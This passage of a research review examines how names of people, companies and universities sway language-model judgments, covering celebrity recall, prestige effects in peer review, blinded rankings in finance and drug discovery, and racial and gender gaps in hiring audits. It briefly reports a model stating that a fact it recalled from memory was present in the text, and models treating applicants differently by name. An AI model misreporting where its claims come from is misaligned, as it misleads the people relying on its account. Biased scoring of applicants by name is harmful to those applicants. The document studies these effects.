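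In hiring, the reminder may also be false. If Pellinger did write the respected accounting guide, telling the model that she is not the well-known Pellinger misinforms it. It would be more honest to tell the model to ignore outside knowledge whether or not she is that person, but Wang and Song did not test such an instruction.

They also ran each text with and without the name and flagged any disagreement between the two answers. Luna's answers disagreed in 12.5% of cases, and using the answer given without the name in those cases raised its accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. The check doubles the number of queries, and it would be harder to use on ratings because they vary between runs.

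### Famous first names in older models

In *You are grounded!* (2020), Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord studied what earlier language models associated with first names alone. They gave each model a phrase ending in a first name and checked whether it continued with a famous person's surname. The largest version of GPT-2 followed "Donald" with "Trump" with a probability of 71% when there was no other text, and 99% after a phrase about a CNN report. The probability was still 34% when the phrase introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend.

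The source of the training text mattered. With no context, the largest GPT-2, trained on web pages, gave the expected surname for about half of the people prominent in the news, while the original GPT, trained on fiction, gave it for none of them.

Shwartz and colleagues then had the models complete sentences such as "Donald is a", and measured how negative the completions were. For the largest GPT-2, "Donald" scored 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.33 across all names. The most negative name was "Alice", which belonged to no one on their lists of famous people, so a name can evidently have bad associations without belonging to anyone notorious.

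They also swapped pairs of names in short reading-comprehension questions. One model changed its answer about 10% of the time. Models trained on puzzles that use names interchangeably did so 2.5% of the time or less, which suggests that further training can weaken the effect. They give the hypothetical example of a CV screening system that rejects a candidate called Donald because of associations with the name, but they did not test such a system.

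Wang and Song's controls, which combined a celebrity's first name with a different surname, are the closest recent check. They produced neither unsupported labels nor a reliable change in ratings. A real applicant called Donald would usually have a different surname too, and that may be enough to stop the models from associating the applicant with the celebrity. Wang and Song did not measure the tone of what the models wrote, so their experiment cannot rule out that the associations persist in a weaker form.

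### Surnames of prominent families

A surname such as Rockefeller suggests both particular people and a social class. In *Algorithmic Inheritance*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) tested such names on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each of the United States and Thailand, they chose 50 surnames from the Forbes lists of the richest people, 50 from prominent dynasties or families with royal connections, and 50 common ones. They also made a misspelled variant of each, for 600 surnames in all. The model rated each surname from 0 to 10 on ten questions, including how likely a hiring manager would be to shortlist the person for an executive job and how likely a lender would be to approve a loan.

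Given only a surname, the model rated members of prominent families as richer. American dynastic names scored 2.2 points higher than common names on wealth. Effects on decisions were smaller and did not always favor the elite. Thai dynastic names gained 0.14 points for executive jobs, while American ones lost 0.57 for entry-level jobs. One American result is unreliable as printed, because the estimated gain for rich surnames in executive hiring, 0.124, falls outside its confidence interval of 0.200 to 0.680.

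The misspelled variants resemble Wang and Song's near-miss names. In Thailand, variants of dynastic names still raised the model's estimate of intelligence by 0.51 points, but variants generally lacked the dynastic names' advantage in decisions and sometimes did worse than common names. This is consistent with the model's knowledge of real families affecting its decisions, but the model could also be penalizing unusual spellings.

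Listing qualifications alongside the surname reduced the surname's effect on perceived intelligence, and with strong qualifications dynastic names no longer had a reliable advantage. The paper concludes that some bias remains when qualifications are poor, but the evidence is weak because the advantage it cites, 0.087 points for Thai dynastic names, has a confidence interval that just includes zero.

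The design does not separate knowledge about particular families from group association. The Thai case comes closer because a 1913 law gives each family its own surname. In the United States, Walton and Johnson appeared on both the rich and the common lists. Elite names were also rarer, so rarity could explain some of the differences.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* compared ten elite Chilean surnames with ten common ones and, to control for rarity, ten rare ones. It tested eight newer models on 192 invented profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. When forced to guess the kind of school and university a person had attended, Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 more points out of 100 on high-status options for elite surnames than for common ones, but its scores for otherwise identical applicants differed by only 0.01 points. The difference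 in scores was small enough to count as practically zero for five of the eight models. Results for the other three were less certain but showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

The profiles in the Chilean study contained relevant evidence, whereas Pataranutaporn and colleagues report effects on decisions from surnames alone. The models and countries also differed, so the evidence may not fully explain the different results. Still, both studies and Wang and Song's experiment, which used thin notes, suggest that a prominent name matters most when the model has little else to judge.

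### Tests of less famous people

No published experiment appears to put the names of real but modestly known people into job applications and compare them with control names. Peer-review experiments swap authors' names, but they test judgments of papers rather than applicants.

Some researchers have taken precautions against the problem without measuring it. *LLM-AR* (2025) used a language model to predict the success of 6,000 American startup founders, most of whose companies had raised between $100,000 and $4 million. The researchers converted the profiles into numbers, partly to stop the model from recalling who the founders were. They did not compare the results with predictions from named profiles, so the study does not show whether recall would have changed the predictions.

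Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news stories and had seven models judge whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. The politicians were among those most often mentioned in the news, but they came from many countries and parties, so some were probably little known abroad. The study also matched each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country of origin.

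The experiment measured inconsistency by the average entropy of the labels, which is zero if every name in a sentence gets the same label and grows as the labels become more mixed. Every model was inconsistent in every language tested. Replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency, which is evidence that knowledge about particular politicians affected the labels. The replacement also slightly improved accuracy in most cases. The inconsistency that remained with the invented names must have come from something else, such as what a name suggests about gender or nationality.

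A follow-up by Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used sentences written so that the text alone determined the correct answer. The name still affected the results in tests of 984 politicians on 16 openly available models. Jacinda Ardern had the most favorable average score across all tasks, and Donald Trump had the least favorable. In the task of judging politicians' leadership, the ten with the most favorable scores were all women, although women made up only about a fifth of the sample.

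This result does not necessarily contradict Wang and Song's finding that explicit text always overrides memory, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and Song counted the labels that models chose. In their 2026 study, Elbouanani and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to each possible label, which can shift without changing the model's choice. They also scored each shift relative to the usual spread between names in the same sentence, so a tiny shift could get a large score if the other names barely differed. They used no invented names as controls, so the advantage for women could reflect an association with women as a group rather than knowledge of the people named.

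*Characterizing Bias* (2025) offers limited evidence against a general preference for celebrities. It had models choose from lists of 20 Chinese names, two of which belonged to well-known celebrities. One model, Baichuan-2, chose each of them less than 1% of the time, compared with 5% for random choice. Two names are too few to conclude much.

### From celebrities to ordinary applicants

Most applicants are far less recognizable than a film star. On average, 40% of Li and Shi's models recognized a given working researcher. If models used their memory of these researchers as readily as Luna used its memory of celebrities, the 17-point occupation effect would shrink to about 7 points. It might well be even smaller, since Claude and Gemini showed no such effect and Luna relied on its memory less for people who had been in the public eye only briefly.

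However, knowledge about modestly known people might affect a model's judgment more easily than knowledge about celebrities, even though the model has less of it. A model can reasonably treat a plumber called Sheryl Crow as a namesake of the singer, but it has no similar reason to discount what it knows about a modestly known accountant when the CV fits everything it associates with her name.

The existing experiments do not cover that situation. In Wang and Song's texts, the facts either contradicted the model's knowledge of the celebrity, matched it or were missing altogether. Pellinger's CV would match the model's knowledge on most points but omit an important one, such as the guide or the accusation of theft. The facts missing from the texts were also fairly neutral, such as age and country. The experiment's average leadership ratings combined admired and disgraced celebrities, whose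 effects could partly cancel out.

A better test could use people whom some models recognize and others do not. Researchers would take each person's real CV, remove one known fact, and have the models score it repeatedly under the person's name and several control names. If the real name changed the scores only in models that recognized the person, the models' knowledge of that person would be the likely cause. The people involved would need to consent, because researchers would be looking for damaging things that models associate with their names.

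## Experiments that hide the names of companies, institutions and places

Genes and companies, unlike applicants, have no race or gender, so hiding their names shows more clearly how a model's memory of them affects its judgment. Universities fall somewhere in between, because their names also suggest wealth and nationality. Researchers also need nobody's consent to test genes or companies.

### How a blinded comparison works

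The first step in Cuccarese's method, which he calls epistemic blinding, is to decide which entries in the data name something the model may have read about. Each of these names gets the same code in every table, such as Gene_088, so the model can still connect facts from different sources. In a set of job applications, Ruth Pellinger might become Applicant_014 in both her CV and her referee's letter.

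The analyst then looks for other details that reveal the name. Market value and sector together identify most of the largest American companies, and a CV may mention a prize that only one person has won. The analyst can delete such a detail or make it less precise, for example by replacing an exact figure with a range, but leaves column headings, units and anything else the task requires unchanged.

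The analyst shuffles the rows, then sends the coded version and a named version to the same model in separate sessions so that the model can't use the named version to work out the codes. The analyst then turns the codes back into names and compares how many entries the two rankings share, how far each entry moved and what reasons the model gave.

A model can produce different rankings from the same input, so the method also needs a comparison between repeated runs on the same input. For example, if two coded runs share 17 of their top 20 entries, while a coded run and a named run share only 13, then seven entries changed when the names appeared. About three would have changed anyway, so the names account for roughly four. Cuccarese reports no repeated runs, which makes his overlap figures hard to interpret on their own.

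### Drug targets and shares

In the drug experiment, a formula selected 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers. Claude then ranked the best 20 using seven numbers per gene, such as how often tumors carry a mutation in that gene.

| Cancer | Cuccarese's description of the evidence | Genes in both top 20s | Approved drug targets found, with or without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukemia | Strong | 18 | 6 of 6 |
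| Colorectal cancer (one subtype) | Moderate | 18 | 1 of 1 |
| Pancreatic cancer | Concentrated | 16 | 1 of 1 |
| Glioblastoma (one subtype) | Weak | 15 | 3 of 3 |

On average, hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20 candidates. Both versions found all 11 genes that approved drugs already target, so hiding the names did no visible harm. But because both scores were perfect, this check could not show whether either version was better. The formula that selected the candidates had also been developed to rank approved targets highly.

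The KRAS example comes from the colorectal cancer run. When the gene was labeled Gene_088, Claude's justification cited a mutation frequency of 42.1% and other figures from the table. The remark that drugs against it had proved workable appeared only when Claude saw the real name. That remark is more direct evidence of outside knowledge than the gene's rise from fifth to first, which could be partly chance. However, a justification that cited only the table would be weak evidence that the model had used no outside knowledge. In Wang and Song's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied a fact from memory but claimed that it was in the text.

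The coding probably did not fully hide KRAS. The coded table kept its mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer, which Cuccarese gives as an example of a number that identifies the gene. His summary of the coded justification also mentions a "GTPase domain", which is a feature of the KRAS protein and not one of the seven numbers. However, the summary gives a frequency of 38%, so it may describe another run. If Claude guessed the gene, the comparison understates how much its knowledge of KRAS mattered.

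Other genes moved further. In glioblastoma, the well-known cancer gene PTEN rose from 15th to 3rd when Claude saw the gene names, while the obscure DPP8 fell from 3rd to 9th despite having the strongest combined signal in the set. These are selected examples from single runs, so measuring fame across all the ranked genes would better test whether Claude favored famous ones.

Cuccarese also had a model choose the 20 most attractive investments from the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, using figures on price, growth, profitability and dividends. He adjusted the figures for each sector so that a company's size would not reveal its identity. Over five runs with different random seeds, the named and coded lists shared 12 to 14 companies, so 30% to 40% of the picks changed. Two health insurers, Elevance and Cigna, moved up in four of the five runs when the data included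 their stock symbols. Chance is less likely to explain these repeated moves in the same direction than the low overlap. Cuccarese attributes the changes to brand recognition, but these insurers are not among the most famous companies in the index.

### Company names in news and filings

Finance researchers hide company names when they test trading strategies on old news, because a model's training data may include what happened next. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, distinguished two ways a model's knowledge of a company could affect its judgment. Look-ahead bias comes from training data about how the share price responded to the news. Distraction comes from anything else the model associates with the company, such as a general impression that it does well.

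GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model whose training text ended in September 2021, classified headlines from 2015 to 2022 as good or bad for the company's share price. A simulated investor bought after good news, bet against the share after bad news, and closed each position within a day. In a second version, the word "Blahblahblah" replaced the company's name and its best-known products. The table gives average daily returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

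| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names hidden | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Collected from the web | After the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | Before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | After the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

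Knowing how the price had responded could only have raised returns, so hiding the names should have lowered returns before the cutoff. Returns rose instead, and Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction reduced returns by more than look-ahead knowledge increased them. For large companies, hiding the names may have raised returns even after the cutoff, when the model could not have known the outcomes, but that difference could be due to chance.

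Later outcomes and general impressions are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. When a headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan, GPT-3.5 classified it as bad news for Allergan with the name shown and good news with the name hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%. The model's answer with the name shown may reflect training data about the collapse. Glasserman and Lin would still count this as distraction, because the collapse came long after the simulated trade.

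Telling a model to ignore later events does not solve the problem of memorization. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to disregard everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for later quarters covered by its training text, and 40% for quarters after that text ended. GPT-4o had also memorized share prices, especially those of prominent companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a correct forecast for any period covered by the training text is equally consistent with skill and recall, so only data from after that text ends can separate the two.

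*Discussion*, a set of slides from the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research (ABFER), summarizes another team's estimate of how much recall contributes to a model's forecasts. The team measured how likely the model was to have already learned about each news item. When this likelihood was one standard deviation higher, the link between the model's forecasts and share returns was about 32% stronger. After the training cutoff, the likelihood made no reliable difference.

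In 2025, Joseph Engelberg, William Mullins and co-authors proposed a more thorough way to hide companies, called "entity neutering". One model masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text until a second model cannot recognize the company. According to a seminar notice from the Universidad de Chile, the researchers tested this on more than 500,000 news articles. Where the company could no longer be identified, the original and neutered versions received the same sentiment label more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well. The researchers treat the remaining difference in predictions as an upper limit on look-ahead bias.

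Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Anonymization and Information Loss* that such a difference can also arise because hiding details removes useful information. They used GPT-4o mini to score 2,488 transcripts of companies' calls with investors, all from after its training cutoff, for the risk that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. In the original transcripts, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1 percentage point higher chance of a downgrade. With details hidden, the figure was 4.7 or 4.9 points, depending on the method. The model could not have remembered these downgrades, so the drop must have come from the lost information. They give the example of a company laying off 10,000 people, which may be a sign of collapse at a failing retailer but of discipline at a profitable technology company.

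The example suggests that general knowledge of a company helps, but the results support this only weakly. Both methods hid numbers and dates as well as names. GPT-4o mini could still identify 67% of the companies after the simpler method and only 9% after the more thorough one, entity neutering, yet predictions weakened by almost the same amount. If the loss had come mainly from not knowing the company, entity neutering should have weakened predictions more.

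Hiding names makes little difference in some tasks. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) tested a specialized model on headlines about mergers and takeovers, scoring it on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The model scored only about 0.14 with organizations' names visible, so it had little predictive power to lose, and hiding the names lowered its score by 0.003.

### Authors and universities on the same paper

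A similar experiment with institutions uses peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, and changes only a paper's author line. In a 2022 study by Jürgen Huber and co-authors, 65.4% of human reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper when they saw the name of its little-known author, compared with 22.6% when they saw the name of its other author, a Nobel laureate.

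In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues made 27 versions of each of 330 economics papers. Twenty carried different authors' names (ten leading economists and ten invented people), six carried different universities, and one was anonymous. Three of the four models tested, including GPT-4o mini, rated papers higher when they carried the name of a top male economist or an elite university than when they were anonymous. The study is inconsistent about whether the fourth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also favored elite universities.

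Comparing named and anonymous versions mixes the effect of a prestigious name with the effect of having any name at all. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the second effect can be larger. They collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten papers from a leading journal, using 40 invented authors at four universities. Showing an author and university lowered the rate of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, even though half of the named versions listed little-known universities. The choice of university mattered less. Compared with Harvard and Stanford, two less prestigious universities in the same states raised the rejection rate by only 0.5 points, a difference Howell and colleagues consider statistically fragile. They also lowered quality scores by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer.

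Even with the author line removed, GPT-4o mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers, apparently because its training text included earlier versions or news coverage. Howell and colleagues had to change titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the writers.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It tested nine models on 252 machine-learning papers, using invented authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Most comparisons ended in a tie, from about 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 97% for the larger of two Llama models. When ratings differed, every model favored the highly ranked university more often. On papers that a conference had accepted, GPT-4o mini favored the highly ranked university in 15.3% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 6.2%.

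Macharla Vasu and colleagues also averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that a model gave it. On accepted papers, the small model Ministral 8B favored highly ranked universities in 68.6% of comparisons using these averages, but in only 4.3% using its final ratings. The 68.6% figure counts differences as small as a hundredth of a point, so it is evidence of a consistent preference but not of a large one. Some reviews stated the preference openly, as Claude's justification did for KRAS. One treated the University of Lagos as a possible sign of limited resources, and another called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon University "a good sign".

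Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no such effect in two other models on 165 papers. The average score under prestigious universities was within 0.02 points of the anonymous score for both models, and invented small institutions lowered it by at most 0.05. Neither kind of affiliation changed how many deliberately inserted errors the models caught. But the models' scores also barely varied with the quality of the papers. When the papers were reviewed without figures, the models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2, while human averages ran from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. The lack of an effect is therefore weak evidence that affiliations don't influence the models' judgments, as with Claude's uniform ratings in Wang and Song's experiment.

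A university's name also indicates a place. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' lower-ranked group included universities in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared MIT, Harvard and the London School of Economics with universities in South Africa, Singapore and Thailand. A preference for the first three could reflect academic reputation, national wealth or how often English text mentions each university. Howell and colleagues kept location roughly constant by pairing universities within the same state and still found a small effect, so location doesn't fully explain the preference.

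These studies tested judgments of papers, whereas employers judge people. Howell and colleagues came closer to hiring when they had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent 8,000 CVs, each from a name, a field and a university. The model gave permanent posts far more often to academics at prestigious universities, although permanent posts are actually more common at less research-intensive universities. A model could fill gaps in a real applicant's record with similar assumptions about her employer, but the study does not show that it would, because the model wrote CVs and did not score them.

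### Model judges that compare records

Developers often use one language model to grade another system's output. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, tested how much these judges depend on names when deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. They took 500 pairs that did match from each of three collections, two from general databases covering subjects such as films and one from two medical vocabularies. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the pairs from 0 to 10, using three prompts.

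Hiding the names lowered the score by more than two points for 18% to 69% of the medical pairs, depending on the model and prompt, but for only 0% to 16% of the general pairs. No other change had a comparable effect on the medical pairs. Even removing half of the supporting details lowered the score that much for fewer than 7% of them.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal suggest that medical terms are rare in training text, so a judge has little to recognize once the names are hidden. They did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that the two medical vocabularies describe their entries with different kinds of properties, so similar names may be the best evidence that two records match. Using the names would then be part of the task, which it is not when scoring a CV. The judges may also have needed the names less in the general collections because they could recognize a film from its director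 and date. Since the test included only true matches, it cannot show whether hiding names made the judges worse at telling matches from non-matches or just less likely to call any pair a match.

### Weak evidence and close decisions

Several of these results suggest that names matter most when the other evidence is weak. In Cuccarese's drug experiment, the overlap was highest where the evidence was strong and lowest where it was weak. But the difference was only three genes out of 20 and came from single runs. Colorectal cancer and leukemia also had the same overlap, although the evidence for one was weaker. The medical records fit the pattern too, but the names in them were part of the evidence.

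Peer review offers little support for this pattern. In six of the nine models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, the advantage of highly ranked universities in final ratings was larger for rejected papers than for accepted ones, but never by more than 2.5 percentage points. A rejected paper may be weaker, but the model still has its whole text. The S&P 500 experiment also counts against a simple version of the pattern, because a third of the model's picks changed even though it had plenty of figures for every company.

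How clearly the evidence separates the candidates may matter more. Among 500 companies, the 20th and 30th best may be almost tied, so a slight preference for a familiar name can decide which makes the list. Chance also changes a ranking most easily when candidates are nearly tied, which is another reason to repeat each version.

A direct test would vary the amount of evidence in the same files and run every version with and without names. Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied the amount of evidence, but only in anonymous papers. They gave Google's Gemma model between 0.1% and 100% of the papers' text and found that with 1% or less, its ratings hardly distinguished papers in top journals from those in lesser ones. Repeating the exercise with famous economists' names on the papers could have shown whether the model relied on the names when it had little text.

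### Which ranking was better

Suppose that, over repeated runs, a model consistently ranks Pellinger third when her name is shown and ninth when a code replaces it. Her name evidently helped her, but the comparison cannot show which rank she deserved. The model may have credited her with the accounting guide she wrote, or with the career of someone else with the same name.

Choosing between the rankings made with and without names requires an outcome to check them against. In finance, the better choice depended on the task. Hiding names raised simulated returns on Glasserman and Lin's older headlines, while hiding names and numbers together weakened Wu and colleagues' forecasts. An employer has much less outcome data, because it sees the later work only of the people it hires. Even if the ranking made with names predicted performance better, the improvement could come from facts absent from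 the files, and those scores would still lack evidential validity.

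## Name-substitution audits of hiring

Researchers tested how names affect job applicants long before language models existed. In a correspondence experiment, they send fictitious applications in response to real job advertisements, under names typical of different groups, and count the replies. Audits of hiring models use this design, and they measure the effect of the group a model associates with a name rather than what the model remembers about a particular person.

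### Experiments with human employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Most employers received four, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a name typical of Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other had a name typical of White Americans, such as Emily Walsh. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gain as large as that from eight more years of experience. Stronger qualifications also increased callbacks less for résumés with Black names than for those with White names.

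To find names that signal race, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not see as Black. Names can also suggest class, so they compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship.

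For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. An average gap of zero can therefore hide discrimination by models as well as by employers.

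### The same test with a model

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. A model can read both versions in separate sessions, so an auditor can keep everything except the name identical. Suppose the auditor runs N pairs. In b of them only the version with a White name passes, and in c of them only the version with a Black name does. The gap in pass rates is

gap = (b − c) / N

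Pairs in which both versions pass or both fail cancel out. McNemar's test, a standard check on paired results, measures whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Auditors usually pick names that are common within a group and attach them to invented careers, so the model should not associate them with a particular person. Common names do not guarantee this, since models treated some of Wang and Song's synthetic names as the names of known people. The name lists in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people use hiring recommendations, can produce "Gary Johnson", the name of the Libertarian candidate for US president in 2016. Using many names limits the effect of any one name on the results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita,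 Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 full names for each ethnic group and put none of them on more than 12 résumés, so one famous namesake could hardly have changed its averages.

These audits use invented applicants, so they do not measure how a model's knowledge of real people affects its judgments. The housing association's software could give equal average scores to men and women, and to Black and White applicants, and still mark Ruth Pellinger down because of the old forum thread. If an audit finds a gap between groups, the model's knowledge of particular people is unlikely to be the cause.

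### The first audits of models

Keita and colleagues summarize several of the audits published in 2024 and 2025, which tested models that developers have since replaced. Haozhe An and co-authors (2024) had models write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job, and varied the applicants' first names. The models accepted White applicants more often than Hispanic ones, but the acceptance rates differed across 820 versions of the prompt.

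Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on résumé retrieval, in which software picks the résumés that best match a job description. Embedding models convert each text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) reports that the three models favored White-associated names, disadvantaged Black men, and favored female-associated names in 11.1% of cases.

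Huy Nghiem and co-authors (2024) asked models to act as a hiring manager, choose candidates and suggest salaries. They used 320 American first names, 40 for each sex in each of four racial or ethnic groups. The models tended to prefer names typical of White women, and the suggested salaries differed by up to 5% between groups.

Johann Gaebler and co-authors (2024) had models assess applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and gender. Jiafu An and co-authors (2025) had models score about 361,000 résumés and found higher scores for women but lower scores for Black men. The early audits found that names could affect assessments, but they differed on which groups benefited.

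### A reversal between older and newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large American companies, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and their names came from the lists used by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues. The model received the advertisement's employer, job title, location and date, along with one applicant's profile, and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. A second test compared men with women.

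The table shows eight of the models. A positive gap means the model favored White applicants or men, and an asterisk marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Released | Share of applicants advanced in the race test | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
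| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gives the gap of 2.12 points (χ² ≈ 186). The gap matches the one among human employers, but it has to be interpreted differently because GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of applicants. With so few rejections, a gap of this size means that the model rejected Black-named applicants roughly a quarter more often than White-named ones.

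None of the 13 later models significantly favored White applicants. Nine significantly favored Black applicants, although two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favored women. Gao and colleagues suggest that as developers trained the models further to behave acceptably, this training first pushed them past equal treatment and then closer to it. They did not test this explanation, and GLM-5.1, one of the newest models, had the second-largest gap in favor of Black applicants.

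The reversal also depends on a single old model, though it has some support from Haozhe An's study and Wilson and Caliskan's study, which found a White advantage in other older systems. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks also found newer models favoring Black and female candidates by up to 12 points when prompts included realistic detail about the employer. The evidence on gender is less consistent, since women already scored higher in Jiafu An's study.

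Gao and colleagues report that models that favored White names also tended to favor men, but in their published figures the correlation is only about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, and it disappears without GPT-3.5. Among the newer models, then, the result for race is a poor predictor of the result for gender.

GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in almost 12% of pairs, twice as often as GPT-3.5, but these differences nearly canceled out on average because 1,382 favored the White applicant and 1,421 the Black one. The χ² is about 0.5, so there is no sign of a preference for either group. Some of the differences may be random variation between runs. The model also advanced 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although the files were of the same kind. This suggests that something other than the applicants affected its answers.

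### Choosing between two CVs

Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked for the better candidate. Then he swapped the names and asked again. A model that chose only by the rest of the CV would pick men and women equally often, and so would one that always picked the first CV. Most of the models tended to pick the first CV, and the swap keeps that tendency from being mistaken for a gender preference.

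Across 70 professions and 30,690 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favored women. For every 100 pairs of CVs, the models chose the woman under both arrangements in about 14 more pairs than they chose the man under both. The preference was stronger in professions where more women work. When the CVs also stated the candidate's gender, the models chose the woman 58.9% of the time.

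When the same models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and no individual model showed a reliable difference. Rozado had expected comparisons to reveal preferences that separate ratings might not. A model can give two similar CVs an 8, but if it has to choose between them, a slight preference may determine its choice. An employer whose software compares applicants directly therefore learns little from an audit of separate ratings.

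Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" for the man and "Candidate B" for the woman. The models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. When he alternated the labels between the sexes, they chose men and women equally often. The models slightly preferred the letter A, so even a neutral placeholder can affect a comparison.

Language models wrote the CVs, and the two in each pair were of similar quality. Real applicants usually differ more, so the name would have less influence on the choice. Rozado points out, however, that employers often have to choose between final candidates who are closely matched.

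### Caste and ethnicity in newer models

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested whether names affected the judgments of four openly available models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-oss-120b. They wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India, in fields such as law, medicine and software. They compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects, with other Indian surnames. Neither scores nor shortlisting differed significantly between the two sets of surnames.

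They also tested 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three of the four models showed no significant differences between groups, but Nemotron 3 Ultra showed 29. Its median score for the same orthopedic surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. A finding about one model therefore may not apply to another, even among models available to employers today. GPT-oss-120b showed no significant racial gap in this test or in Gao and colleagues' test.

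The same résumé sometimes received very different scores under different names. GPT-oss-120b gave a software engineer's résumé 85 under both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy". When Roy and colleagues removed two required qualifications, the score fell to 55 for Nadar and 78 for Duraisamy. They classify Nadar as a protected-group name, but in other examples the protected-group name scored higher. Roy and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and scores can vary between runs, so the names may not have caused the differences. Still, the examples illustrate how a model could pass a test of group averages and treat an individual applicant oddly.

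### Salaries, and the words around a name

Keita and colleagues studied the salaries a model recommends for applicants. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name and title, pronouns, a line about clubs and languages, and a few descriptive phrases. For example, a man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager".

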